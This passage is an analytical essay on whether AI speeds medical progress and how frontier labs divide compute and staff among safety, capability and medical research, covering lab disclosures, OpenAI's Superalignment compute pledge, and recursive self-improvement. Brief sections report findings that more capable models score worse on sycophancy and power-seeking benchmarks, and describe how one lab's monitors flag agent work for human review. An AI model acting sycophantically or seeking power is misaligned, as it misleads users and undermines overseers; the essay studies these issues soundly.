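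The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit affiliated with OpenAI, takes a similar view. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announces more than $125 million in grants for scientific datasets. Mahajan and Trefethen think many of the remaining breakthroughs will require new observations as well as new models. One grant will pay for measurements across hundreds of tumours, to help scientists design cancer vaccines for individual patients. Another will fund a test of whether researchers can obtain and publish the records of failed drug programmes, which companies usually keep private.

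This is telling because the foundation has every reason to believe in OpenAI's models, yet it is still paying for observations. It also wants better models, so its spending on observations doesn't imply that they are useless. A World Economic Forum article (2026) seems to go too far in claiming that AI cannot unlock the complexity of cancer treatment without shared standards and pooled data, however powerful the algorithms become. A better model can get more out of incomplete data and suggest which experiment would be most informative, but its advantage shrinks if nobody runs the experiment.

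Amodei accepts much of this. He lists data, the speed of the physical world and biological complexity as the main obstacles. He is "very skeptical" that any AI could deliver a century of progress in one year, because some experiments have to follow others. He thinks AI will find ways around many of these obstacles over time, for instance by inventing laboratory tests that replace work on animals.

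His own argument therefore implies a limit to what stronger AI can add. Going from today's models to his "powerful AI" might speed up biology enormously, but once progress is limited by how fast experiments can be run, a model ten times more capable would not bring cures ten times sooner.

### Whether better drugs can pass trials faster

Amodei argues that trials are slow because most drugs barely work. The average new cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge studies to tell whether it does more good than harm. A drug with a large, obvious benefit could get through trials much faster.

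The statistics support him on trial size. Under a common rule of thumb, the number of patients needed is inversely proportional to the square of the drug's effect. If a weak drug needs 400 patients in each group, one with twice the effect needs about 100. A smaller trial is cheaper and usually fills sooner.

Amodei's main example is the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which regulators approved in nine months. He thinks two months would have been enough, and that about a year from start to finish is realistic for future drugs that work very well.

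Javorsky told the Center for Humane Technology that COVID-19 was an unusually easy case for several reasons. People who caught the virus showed symptoms within 7–10 days, so researchers soon knew whether the vaccine worked. Cancer and Alzheimer's develop over decades, and she says most trials of treatments for them have to follow patients for five or six years. Scientists had also been developing and testing mRNA technology for more than a decade before COVID-19.

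Javorsky's objection considerably weakens Amodei's one-year figure. A strong drug reduces the number of patients a trial needs, but the disease doesn't progress faster in the patients who get the placebo. The two could disagree less if scientists found reliable early signs of success, such as a substance in the blood that predicts whether a patient will later decline. Javorsky wants more investment in AI tools for finding such signs. Researchers would first have to run long studies to establish that each sign predicts how patients fare.

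AI can speed up some of the paperwork. According to Constantin, Anthropic's founders say their models can cut the time it takes to write clinical trial reports "from months to minutes". That would take months off a process that lasts years.

Reducing the number of drugs that fail would matter more. Mahajan and Trefethen say that about 90% of drug candidates fail in clinical trials, often because scientists cannot predict how the body will absorb and distribute them. One of the foundation's grants goes to OpenADMET, a project that will collect data on absorption and distribution and hold open competitions to see which models predict them best. Javorsky likewise says that more than 90% of treatments that work in mice do nothing useful in people. Models that could predict these failures before trials would also ease the shortage of trial patients, since each approved drug would need fewer of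 them.

Even a drug that works can fail commercially. Javorsky describes companies that found promising antibiotics, some with the help of AI, but could not afford to take them through approval. Doctors hold new antibiotics in reserve to keep bacteria from becoming resistant, so very few are sold. Better AI might lower the cost of development, but governments or charities may still have to pay for drugs that society wants but that aren't profitable.

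### A worked example

An example with invented figures helps separate the benefit of faster discovery from the benefit of fewer failures. In this example, discovery takes 5 years and trials take 7, so a new medicine takes 12 years. Each year, 100 candidates enter trials and 10% succeed, which gives 10 approvals.

If AI made discovery ten times faster, the 5 years would shrink to six months and the total to 7.5 years. Making discovery instant would save only another six months, because trials would still take 7 years.

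If only 100 candidates can enter trials each year and 10% succeed, faster discovery leaves the number of approvals at 10 a year. Raising the success rate to 20% doubles approvals to 20 a year, even if each medicine still takes 12 years to develop.

The table counts approvals from a new research programme that starts from nothing. All the figures are invented.

| Change | Years from start to approval | Approvals in the first 10 years | Approvals in the first 20 years |
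|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 0 | 80 |
| Discovery ten times faster | 7.5 | 25 | 125 |
| Instant discovery | 7 | 30 | 130 |
| Success rate of 20% | 12 | 0 | 160 |
| Instant discovery and success rate of 20% | 7 | 60 | 260 |
| As above, with trials cut to 4 years | 4 | 120 | 320 |

Over ten years, speed matters most, because a medicine that takes 12 years to develop arrives too late. Over twenty years, doubling the success rate achieves more than making discovery instant. Improving everything at once brings the largest gains, and this is roughly what Amodei has in mind.

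The example also shows how demanding his latest forecast is. If trials take seven years, a medicine has to enter them by late 2029 to be available by November 2036. Anthropic's most advanced candidate will not be ready for a first human trial until late 2028 at the earliest. Marcus quotes Nicolas Kirchuk, who runs a company developing cancer drugs and thinks trial times alone make a cure within a decade very hard. Kirchuk thinks it is realistic to turn advanced cancer into a chronic disease that people live with, as many now do with HIV.

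### Current models, better models and self-improvement

People who say medicine needs AI may mean that doctors and scientists should use today's models more widely, that they need better models, or that they need recursive self-improvement. People often present evidence for wider use as if it supported all three claims.

The case for using AI more widely in medicine is strong, and wider use requires no new frontier model. Existing models have helped clinicians in Nairobi make fewer errors, though without a clear benefit to patients, and they save drug companies many hours of document work. Javorsky cites estimates that administration wastes 30–40% of health-care spending, and thinks AI could free some of that money for treating patients. Hospitals could start on this now. Constantin (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises* that Amodei thinks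 the fairest criticism of AI companies, including his own, is that they have failed to deliver. Using existing models more widely would be the quickest way to answer that criticism.

There is also good evidence that better models would help. In Anthropic's binder test, the stronger of two Claude models had a higher success rate overall. Claude still failed to design a protein that would bind several different scorpion toxins, and nobody can yet predict well how most drugs will behave in people. A better model might solve some of these problems, but it could be a specialised model with better training data, as OpenADMET hopes, rather than a more powerful general one. Nobody has yet compared how much patients would gain from spending the same sum on general models, specialised models or new data.

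The evidence that medicine needs recursive self-improvement is much weaker. None of the medical results described so far depended on an AI system building its own successor. The argument is indirect, that self-improvement would produce better models sooner and those models would produce cures sooner. If it brought a useful model forward by two years, the resulting medicines would arrive about two years earlier at best, and the gain would be smaller if trials had no room for more candidates.

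A stronger version of the argument would be that developers can't build powerful enough AI without recursive self-improvement. Amodei's 2024 case for cures did not rely on that claim. He thought powerful AI might arrive as early as 2026, and he rejected the idea that an intelligence improving itself would solve every scientific problem almost at once. In the September 2026 essay that repeats his hopes for medicine, he writes that recursive self-improvement must be pursued "very carefully, if at all". He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Such a delay could still lead to deaths if it held up a model that would have found a cure.

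Labs can also restrict self-improvement without restricting medicine. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes a new Anthropic rule. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable. The rule does not cover medical research, so a biologist could use the new model during those two weeks while Anthropic's capability researchers waited. Häggström finds the period absurdly short.

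## How labs divide computing power and staff

Anthropic's 14-day rule restricts only one use of compute. Outsiders would need to know how much compute medical research, self-improvement and safety research each get to tell whether either of the first two takes compute away from the third. Anthropic appears to be the only frontier lab that has published any of this information, and its figure covers a single week.

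### Anthropic's disclosure

On 17 September 2026, days after Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown, Anthropic released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It gives figures on how much of the company's AI research is performed by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reports that Anthropic included compute partly because outsiders can verify it more easily than most other inputs to research. Hiding a building full of chips is harder than changing a researcher's job title.

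The estimate that safety work took about 6% of AI research and development compute comes from this release and covers 13–20 July 2026.

The other 94% included more than ordinary capability research. According to IT之家, Anthropic excluded from the safety total any work that improves both safety and capability. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably would probably count as such work. Anthropic also excluded the compute that runs its safeguard classifiers, so it describes 6% as a conservative estimate.

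The 6% is also a share of research compute only, so it leaves out the compute used to answer customers' requests. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a hypothetical lab that spends 64% of its compute on capability research, 4% on other research and 4% on safeguard classifiers. Most of the rest serves customers or sits idle. If all the "other research" is safety research, the lab could truthfully report that safety research takes 4% of its total compute or about 6% of its research compute. It could also truthfully report 11% by counting the classifiers as both safety and research compute.

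News reports disagree about what a further figure of 12% measures. IT之家 reports that safety research took 12% of the compute used for AI-driven research, while EconoTimes reports that AI-driven research took 12% of all research compute.

If IT之家 is right, AI-driven research devoted a larger share of its compute to safety than the rest of Anthropic's research did. It also can't have used more than half of the research compute, because 12% of anything above half would exceed the 6% that went to safety in total. If EconoTimes is right, AI-driven research used twice as much compute as safety research, and nobody outside the company knows how much of it concerned safety. IT之家 explains the method more fully, which is some reason to prefer its version.

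The safety share also depends on which week is measured. If Anthropic had started a large training run on 14 July, the share would have dropped even if safety researchers had kept all their chips. Anthropic calls its measurements prototypes, and IT之家 notes that labs still lack a common method and independent checks. No outside evaluator has yet confirmed the 6% figure, but Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams.

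Some scientists have asked for much more than 6%. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on leading companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Budgets also cover salaries, and safety research uses relatively little compute, so Anthropic probably spends more than 6% of its total research budget on safety. It has not published the figures that would show how much more.

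### What other labs have published

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to have published a comparable split. Kaplan writes that labs rarely share even data on how quickly their models improve. But in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan replied with Anthropic's record. Both records help in judging the speed of progress, but neither shows how the company divides its chips among teams.

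Epoch AI, an outside organization, estimated in *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025) that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, roughly $5 billion on research and training and $2 billion on serving users. Less than half of the $5 billion went to the final training runs of released models. The estimate does not separate safety research from the rest.

Google DeepMind would be harder to estimate from outside because its parent company also uses its data centres for search, video and cloud customers.

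Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026) that every frontier lab should regularly report how it uses its compute. Independent auditors would check that the chips they know about are doing what the company claims, and that the company has no others. Without the second check, a lab could report a generous safety share for one data centre and do its capability research in a hidden one.

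### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI once committed to a much larger share than Anthropic now reports. In July 2023 it set up a Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and OpenAI's then chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Their announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), promised the effort 20% of the compute OpenAI had "secured to date", over four years.

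OpenAI promised safety work a fifth of the compute it had secured by July 2023, though many people took this to mean a fifth of all its compute. The promised amount was fixed, and OpenAI's compute then grew very quickly. Sarah Friar, its finance chief, has put its capacity at about 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. A fifth of 0.2 gigawatts is 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2% of the 2025 capacity. The true figure could be higher, because "secured" may have included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. Even so, OpenAI could have kept its promise while safety's share of its compute fell every year.

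By most accounts, OpenAI did not give the safety team led by Sutskever and Leike the 20% of its computing power it had promised. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote on X that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". In Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, Kahn (2024) cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that its compute never came close to 20%.

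One of Kahn's sources also said that nobody had given the team a clear way to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. Under the last interpretation, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise when it dissolved the team. But researchers can't plan four years of work around computing power they may not get until the end.

OpenAI changed the commitment in the summer of 2024, after US senators asked whether the company would honour it. Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company". Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told the senators in a letter that OpenAI had never meant the commitment for one team alone.

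The new wording is more generous in one way, because it drops the phrase about compute secured to date, so the commitment could grow with the company. But it is also much easier to meet, because "safety efforts" could include safeguard classifiers, routine tests before a product launch, and training a chatbot to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic left its classifiers and dual-purpose work out of the 6%, so the two percentages don't show which company does more.

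OpenAI does not appear to have replaced the 2024 wording with a new numerical commitment, or to have published figures showing whether it meets the old one. The episode is still the best-documented case of a frontier lab giving safety researchers less compute than they expected.

### Counting people and papers

Staff numbers could fill some of the gaps, but the available counts are old and cover different things. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of people at the company working on the safety of very advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. This was his own estimate, and it depended on which colleagues he counted as doing that work.

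Google DeepMind's safety group grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the first part of 2024, or about 90% in total, according to *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024). These figures don't show whether the group kept up with the rest of the company, which was also hiring.

Reorganisations make staff counts harder to compare over time. The Information reported in November 2023 that Meta had broken up its Responsible AI team and moved most of its members to the division that builds generative AI products. Some may have continued similar work there, but a count based on team names would have shown almost all of the team as gone.

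Published papers are easier to count than staff or computing power. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 papers on safe AI development published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, or fewer than three a month from the three companies combined. A low count doesn't necessarily mean little work, because one paper may take a week and another may take a team a year.

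Papers may also overstate safety's share of a lab's research. A lab has a commercial reason to keep a better training method secret, and much less reason to hide a study of how models deceive people. If it publishes half of its safety research and a tenth of its capability research, safety will make up a far larger share of its papers than of its work. But a lab may withhold some safety research to keep attackers from learning how its safeguards operate.

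Headcount is also becoming a poorer guide to how much research a team can do. Claude already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development, and a lab can run more copies of it by using more chips. The way a lab divides compute therefore partly determines how it divides labour, and a safety team of 20 people with plenty of compute for agents may do more than a team of 40 with little.

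People and compute still depend on each other. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which progress on methods is proportional to

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

where labour includes both people and AI. The weights are close to the equal ones in Cotra's model. If the formula also holds for safety research, a team that loses half its compute slows by about 27%. It would need about 76% more labour to get back to its earlier pace.

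Tadepalli applies the formula to METR's study of Anthropic, which attributed 80% of the company's recent acceleration to AI. He argues that the share falls below half after accounting for the extra compute that Anthropic would have had reason to give its researchers as AI made them more productive. Safety researchers who can test ideas faster with Claude's help will also need more chips to run the tests, and they will fall behind capability researchers if only the capability researchers get those chips.

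Some safety work depends on human attention, which extra chips can't replace. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring systems flag about 100,000 records of its agents' work each week. The 50 or so with the highest priority, about one in 2,000, go to a human reviewer. If the systems aren't good at picking the right 50, Anthropic would need more reviewers.

### What counts as capability research

All of these percentages depend on how people classify the work. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to set rules for doing so. The goal is a definition that a law or voluntary agreement could use to limit the compute companies devote to making AI more capable.

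Westover and Sheffield set three requirements for the definition. Limiting the work it covers has to slow AI progress substantially. The definition has to remain effective even if companies rename or rearrange their projects to escape it. And reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to apply it, even when they disagree about how much a particular project helps capabilities.

The simplest definition that meets these requirements would cover everything an AI company does. Westover and Sheffield propose a narrower one because they want companies to be able to use their remaining compute to improve safety, and because outside access to models spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do. They therefore exempt "narrow" safety research and "narrow" product development, but they are willing to drop either exemption if it proves too hard to police.

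They would rather count a harmless project as capability research than miss one that speeds up AI progress, and they pay little attention to work that needs little compute. This makes sense for a speed limit, where a missed project defeats the purpose. But it makes the definition a poor measure of how much a lab cares about safety, because ambiguous projects are counted as capability research. Dean and Larsen's rule has the same effect, because it counts compute as capability compute if the work improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety.

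Medical work may or may not count as capability research, depending on what the lab does with the results. In a drug-design run such as Anthropic's protein-binder test, Claude operates design programs and produces a list of proteins. The list is of no use for building a better language model, so the run would probably not count. It would count if Anthropic kept the record of Claude's work and used it to train the next model, though this test was probably too small to matter either way. Dean and Larsen want companies to log whether each internal use of a model feeds into training, so an auditor could check.

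Training a general model on biology tasks is a much clearer case. Dean and Larsen's definition centres on training more capable AI, and the lab's reasons for doing it make no difference. A model that learns to plan a long series of experiments to cure a disease has still become more capable.

A small model that learns only from protein sequences is harder to classify. It can't write code or run machine-learning experiments, so the lab could reasonably call it narrow product development. But Westover and Sheffield prefer to err on the strict side, so they would presumably want evidence that the lab was not reusing the data or training methods for its general models.

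When a drug company pays to ask Claude which compounds it should test, Dean and Larsen count this as serving a customer, a separate category from capability research, unless the lab later trains on the conversation or a paraphrase of it. If the company insists on a contract under which the lab keeps no transcript, an auditor can't read the conversation and has to work from other records, such as the account that sent the request, the model that answered it and the amount of text.

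These rules were designed to limit capability research, for example by moving compute from research to customers. They are much less useful for showing whether medical research displaces safety work. Dean and Larsen would put a drug-design run and a narrow safety experiment in the same category, research that adds little to capabilities, so a lab could halve its safety research, give the freed chips to drug design and publish the same figures as before.

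As a partial remedy, Dean and Larsen suggest that each company describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects from this category, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If medicine used a tenth of the category's compute, a sample would include about three medical projects on average, and only about one sample in 24 would include none. That would be enough to reveal a large medical programme, but not a small change in its size.

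### Why a falling share can hide growth

Even with a clear definition, shares of compute can mislead in the same way as the staff shares of the hypothetical lab with 1,000 employees. If a lab triples its research compute while the safety share falls from 8% to 6%, the amount of compute used for safety still more than doubles.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All research compute | 100 units | 300 units | 3 times as much |
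| Safety share | 8% | 6% | Down 2 percentage points |
| Safety research | 8 units | 18 units | 2.25 times as much |
| All other research | 92 units | 282 units | About 3.07 times as much |

Safety researchers gain 10 units of compute and the rest of the lab gains 190. Other research used to get 11.5 units for every unit that went to safety, and now it gets almost 16.

If labour stayed the same, this would speed up safety research by about 44% and other research by about 66%, according to a rough estimate from Greenblatt's formula.

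If the lab had kept the share at 8%, safety research would have received 24 units, 6 more than it did. The lab may have diverted those 6 units if it refused the safety team's request for 24, but not if the team asked for only 18 because it had no good experiments for the rest.

A rival programme cannot take more computing power from safety work than it uses. If drug design used 2 of the 282 other units, it could account for at most 2 of the 6 missing from safety, and something else would have to account for at least 4.

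### What would show that medicine displaced safety research

The clearest proof that medical research had taken money from safety work would be an internal plan showing that a lab approved a safety budget, started a drug programme, and then cut the safety budget, giving the drug programme as the reason. Few companies would write this down so plainly, and fewer still would publish it.

Records of how the lab assigned its chips would be the next best evidence. They might show that the lab refused safety researchers' requests in weeks when drug-design runs were using suitable chips. But capability and product teams want those chips too. Without the drug runs, the lab might have given them to a team training the next model, in which case the drug runs displaced capability research rather than safety work.

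It would therefore help to know how labs reassign chips when medical work shrinks. If a drug project ends early and safety experiments use its chips, medical work had probably been limiting safety research, but it probably hadn't if the chips go to a training run.

If Anthropic had instead divided the binder test's 37,500 chip-hours the way it divided its research compute in July, safety research would have received 6% of them, or 2,250 chip-hours. A cluster of 1,000 chips supplies that much in a little over two hours. The actual loss to safety research could have been anything from zero to the full 37,500 chip-hours.

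Transfers from safety teams to medical ones would be evidence that medicine is taking staff from safety, as would a freeze on safety vacancies while a lab went on hiring for medicine. Most safety researchers are not trained to develop drugs, and most drug developers would not otherwise be studying deception in language models. If medicine is taking staff from safety anywhere, it is most likely among biologists who understand dangerous pathogens. A lab needs them to test whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon, and they could also be valuable to a drug programme.

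Leaders' attention is also scarce. An executive who spends a morning on a drug partnership can't spend it on a safety review. Outsiders probably can't measure how leaders divide their attention, because no lab publishes its executives' calendars.

No public evidence of any of these kinds appears to exist for any frontier lab. The documented complaints are about other uses of the same resources. Leike blamed products in 2024, well before OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health or its drug-discovery model. Meta moved its responsible AI staff to a product division. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode criticised Anthropic for its "massive" internal use of compute to accelerate AI research. Amodei answered that this was ordinary business and predated the call to slow the frontier, but didn't deny that the amount was large.

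The lack of complaints about medicine is only weak evidence that it does no harm to safety work. Outsiders learned about the Superalignment team's trouble getting chips because Leike resigned and wrote about it, and because several people involved talked to a journalist. A safety researcher who lost chips to a drug project in 2026 might simply have waited for the next free slot. The medical programmes are also growing. Anthropic plans to scale up its drug-development work and does not appear to have published how much compute it uses.

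For now, a lab that wants more compute for medicine can often rent or buy it instead of taking it from another team. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. But Epoch thinks the top labs may hold a much larger share within a few years. Their growth would then depend more directly on global chip production, and giving one team more chips would more often mean taking them from another.

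## How medical, safety and self-improvement research feed one another

A medical or safety project that uses a tiny share of a lab's compute may still speed up the next general model through capability spillover, and a better general model may in turn help medicine and safety. Records of who uses the lab's chips therefore can't show how much one team's work helps another.

### From medicine to general capability

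Medical work can improve a general model in four steps. Scientists use the model on a real drug project and notice where it fails. The lab turns those failures into tests, practice tasks or new software tools. It then trains the next model on the practice tasks. The new model does better at drug work, and perhaps at planning, data analysis or programming in other fields.

Anthropic has described most of this process. In its October 2026 account of six drug partnerships, it wrote that the work had taught it how Claude still needs to improve. *Anthropic's Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes the company's view that the best way to find the obstacles is to "get deeply involved in real drug programs".

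Anthropic also builds tests from biology. *Evaluating Claude For Bioinformatics With BioMysteryBench* describes one in which Claude has to analyse real biological datasets. Earlier tests did not quite measure whether a model can find creative solutions to messy, open-ended research problems. Anthropic says partnerships with researchers also informed improvements in how well Claude Opus 4.5 interprets scientific figures and understands proteins.

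There is much less evidence for the last step, a gain outside biology. A lab could measure this gain by training two copies of a model, one with the biology tasks and one without, and comparing them on machine-learning problems. No lab appears to have published such a comparison.

One project shows how closely medical computing and AI research overlap. Biologists use many specialised, freely available models to predict and design proteins. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reports that an internal general-purpose Claude model sped up more than 30 of them by about four times on average, in just under four weeks. The Claude model also created a low-memory mode that lets scientists model very large molecular complexes on a single server. Earlier, Claude Mythos 5.1 sped up seven such models by up to 2.5 times by rewriting low-level chip instructions and storing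 intermediate results for reuse. Anthropic thinks this work would normally take a team of engineers weeks.

In this case, general capability helped biology. If the biology models used all the chip time allowed for each target in Anthropic's protein-binder test, running them four times faster would cut the cost from $10,000 to $2,500, which more university laboratories could afford.

The biology project could also help AI research. Language models and protein-design programs run on the same chips, and engineers speed up both with the same techniques, so a model that can rewrite a protein-design program can probably also make AI training cheaper. Although the project did not create that skill, it produced more than 30 worked examples with measured results, which would make good practice material for the next model. Anthropic does not appear to have disclosed whether it trains on them.

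Even if medical work improves a model's programming ability, the effect is probably small, because a lab can generate huge numbers of programming tasks without any biology. Medicine is more useful where practice tasks are scarce. A drug project, for example, may last months and involve messy data, and its experts can often tell whether the model's conclusions make sense.

### From safety research to capability

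The best-known spillover from safety research is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Its inventors wanted to train AI systems on goals that nobody can write as a formula. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues, including Amodei, showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which came closer to the behaviour they wanted. A second model learned to predict those choices and used its predictions to score the robot's behaviour, and the robot learned to earn high scores. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach it a backflip.

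OpenAI later applied the method to its language model GPT-3, with people comparing written answers instead of clips. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) found that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The new models also made up facts less often. Training the largest of them on feedback took less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3. OpenAI used the same method to build ChatGPT, which it launched in November 2022.

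Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was meant to make AI follow human wishes, but it also made AI much more useful and easier to sell. Christiano defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that training models to imitate good human answers worked nearly as well, so labs would soon have had useful chatbots anyway. He also argued that holding RLHF back would have left people underestimating AI for longer and made the later change more abrupt. The results from GPT-3 partly support his first argument, because imitation alone brought some of the improvement, but feedback added more.

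Ellen (2024) argues more broadly, in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, that such work inside frontier labs does more harm than good. Methods for inspecting and aligning models help companies turn them into products, she argues, and studies of dangerous abilities can give colleagues ideas for building them. One reader replied that if safety-minded people turn these jobs down, labs will hire people who care less about safety. That is a reason for a careful person to take the job, but it doesn't answer Ellen's point that the work helps companies make products.

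How much a safety project helps capability probably depends on what it produces. A training method that makes a model more helpful has obvious commercial value. A test that reveals deception helps mainly with safety, unless the lab uses it to build a model that customers trust with longer tasks.

### Whether safety scores rise with capability

If more capable models were automatically safer, labs would need little separate safety research. To test whether they are, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked in *Safetywashing* if the models that do best on general benchmarks also do best on safety benchmarks.

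The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the weighted combination of scores that best separated the models. This combination captured about 71% of the variation between the models, and they used it as each model's capability score.

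The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means that the rankings are identical, 0% that they have no consistent relationship, and −100% that one is the reverse of the other. Two capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5%. The researchers treated correlations below 40% as low.

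| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts; researchers use it in experiments on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions about people | 33.2% |
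| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |

A lab could therefore train a larger model, report a higher score on ETHICS and present it as progress in safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing". The negative correlations are more worrying, because they mean more capable models tended to behave worse.

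The results suggest that as models become more capable, they learn what people consider right but don't necessarily become more inclined to do it. Ren and colleagues warn against relying on that distinction without measuring each benchmark.

These correlations compare finished models, so they can't show whether a particular safety technique also raises capability. The study's conclusion about research into supervising very capable AI is also open to question. It found that QuALITY and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, mostly measure capability. But researchers often use such questions to test whether a less capable judge can tell right answers from wrong ones, and the judge's success is different from the model's own score.

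Later work partly supports the study. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability rankings than with one another. Tests of refusal were an exception. Models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often, which a single scale of general ability can't explain.

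Desai and colleagues also found that two benchmarks often rank models similarly because they share a format. This could explain some of the high correlations in the table, since ETHICS, TruthfulQA and QuALITY are all multiple-choice, as are many capability tests. It can't explain all of them, because MT-Bench uses open-ended answers.

The choice of score also affects how closely a safety benchmark's results track general knowledge. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, in which a model reads records of an AI agent's actions and decides whether they were unsafe. Accuracy across safe and unsafe records had a 71% correlation with a test of general knowledge, compared with only 16% for the share of harmless records that a model correctly cleared. R-Judge's main score is also easy to game, since a program that answered "unsafe" every time would beat five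 of the 21 models.

Small samples can mislead too. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −64% between two kinds of safety among seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but the correlation was only 2% among 18 models. The high correlations among Ren's 26 models are unlikely to be flukes, but a correlation of 33% from that many models is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about zero to more than 60%.

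*PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models take dangerous actions, supports the distinction between what a model knows and what it does. Its safety scores had a correlation of only about 10% with the models' standing on a public leaderboard where people vote for the better answer. Labs therefore can't rely on capability research alone to make models behave better.

### How much AI already speeds up AI research

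Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports measurements of Claude's part in the company's research. The measurements cover different parts of the work and vary a good deal in quality.

| Measure | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of new code written by Claude | More than 80% in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025 | Counts lines, whatever their importance |
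| Code added per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level by the second quarter of 2026 | Almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, as Anthropic acknowledges |
| Survey of 130 research staff | The median estimate was about 4 times as much output with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI | People judge their own productivity badly |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months | Another Claude model judged success |
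| Speeding up a small AI training program | About 3 times in May 2025 and 52 times in April 2026 | Someone else had set the goal and the score |
| Choosing the next step in an investigation | Better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026 | Covers only moments when the researcher had taken a wrong turn |

A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the small training program four times faster, so Claude is far better than people at this task. But the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the original program was, so a 52-fold speed-up here does not mean that Anthropic can train a frontier model 52 times faster.

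The last measure concerns judgement, which is closer to what full recursive self-improvement would need. When Anthropic repeated the test on moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. Given the rates in the two tests, researchers would have to choose badly in about two-thirds of cases for Claude to make the better choice more than half the time.

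Staff surveys are particularly weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and found that it gave little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and how the company framed the questions. Anthropic also thinks the fourfold estimate is somewhat too high.

Even if the estimate were right, four times the output on the same chips would make progress on methods only about 2.1 times as fast under the formula Tadepalli used. That is close to METR's estimate of a doubled pace, but the match may be a coincidence because the company's compute was also growing.

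METR's estimate avoids some of the problems with counting code because it concerns how fast the finished models improve. Its plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times the pace of progress from March 2024 to October 2025, as Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But faster improvement could have several causes. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's figures imply a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI alone, but this relies on the 80% share for AI that Tadepalli disputes.

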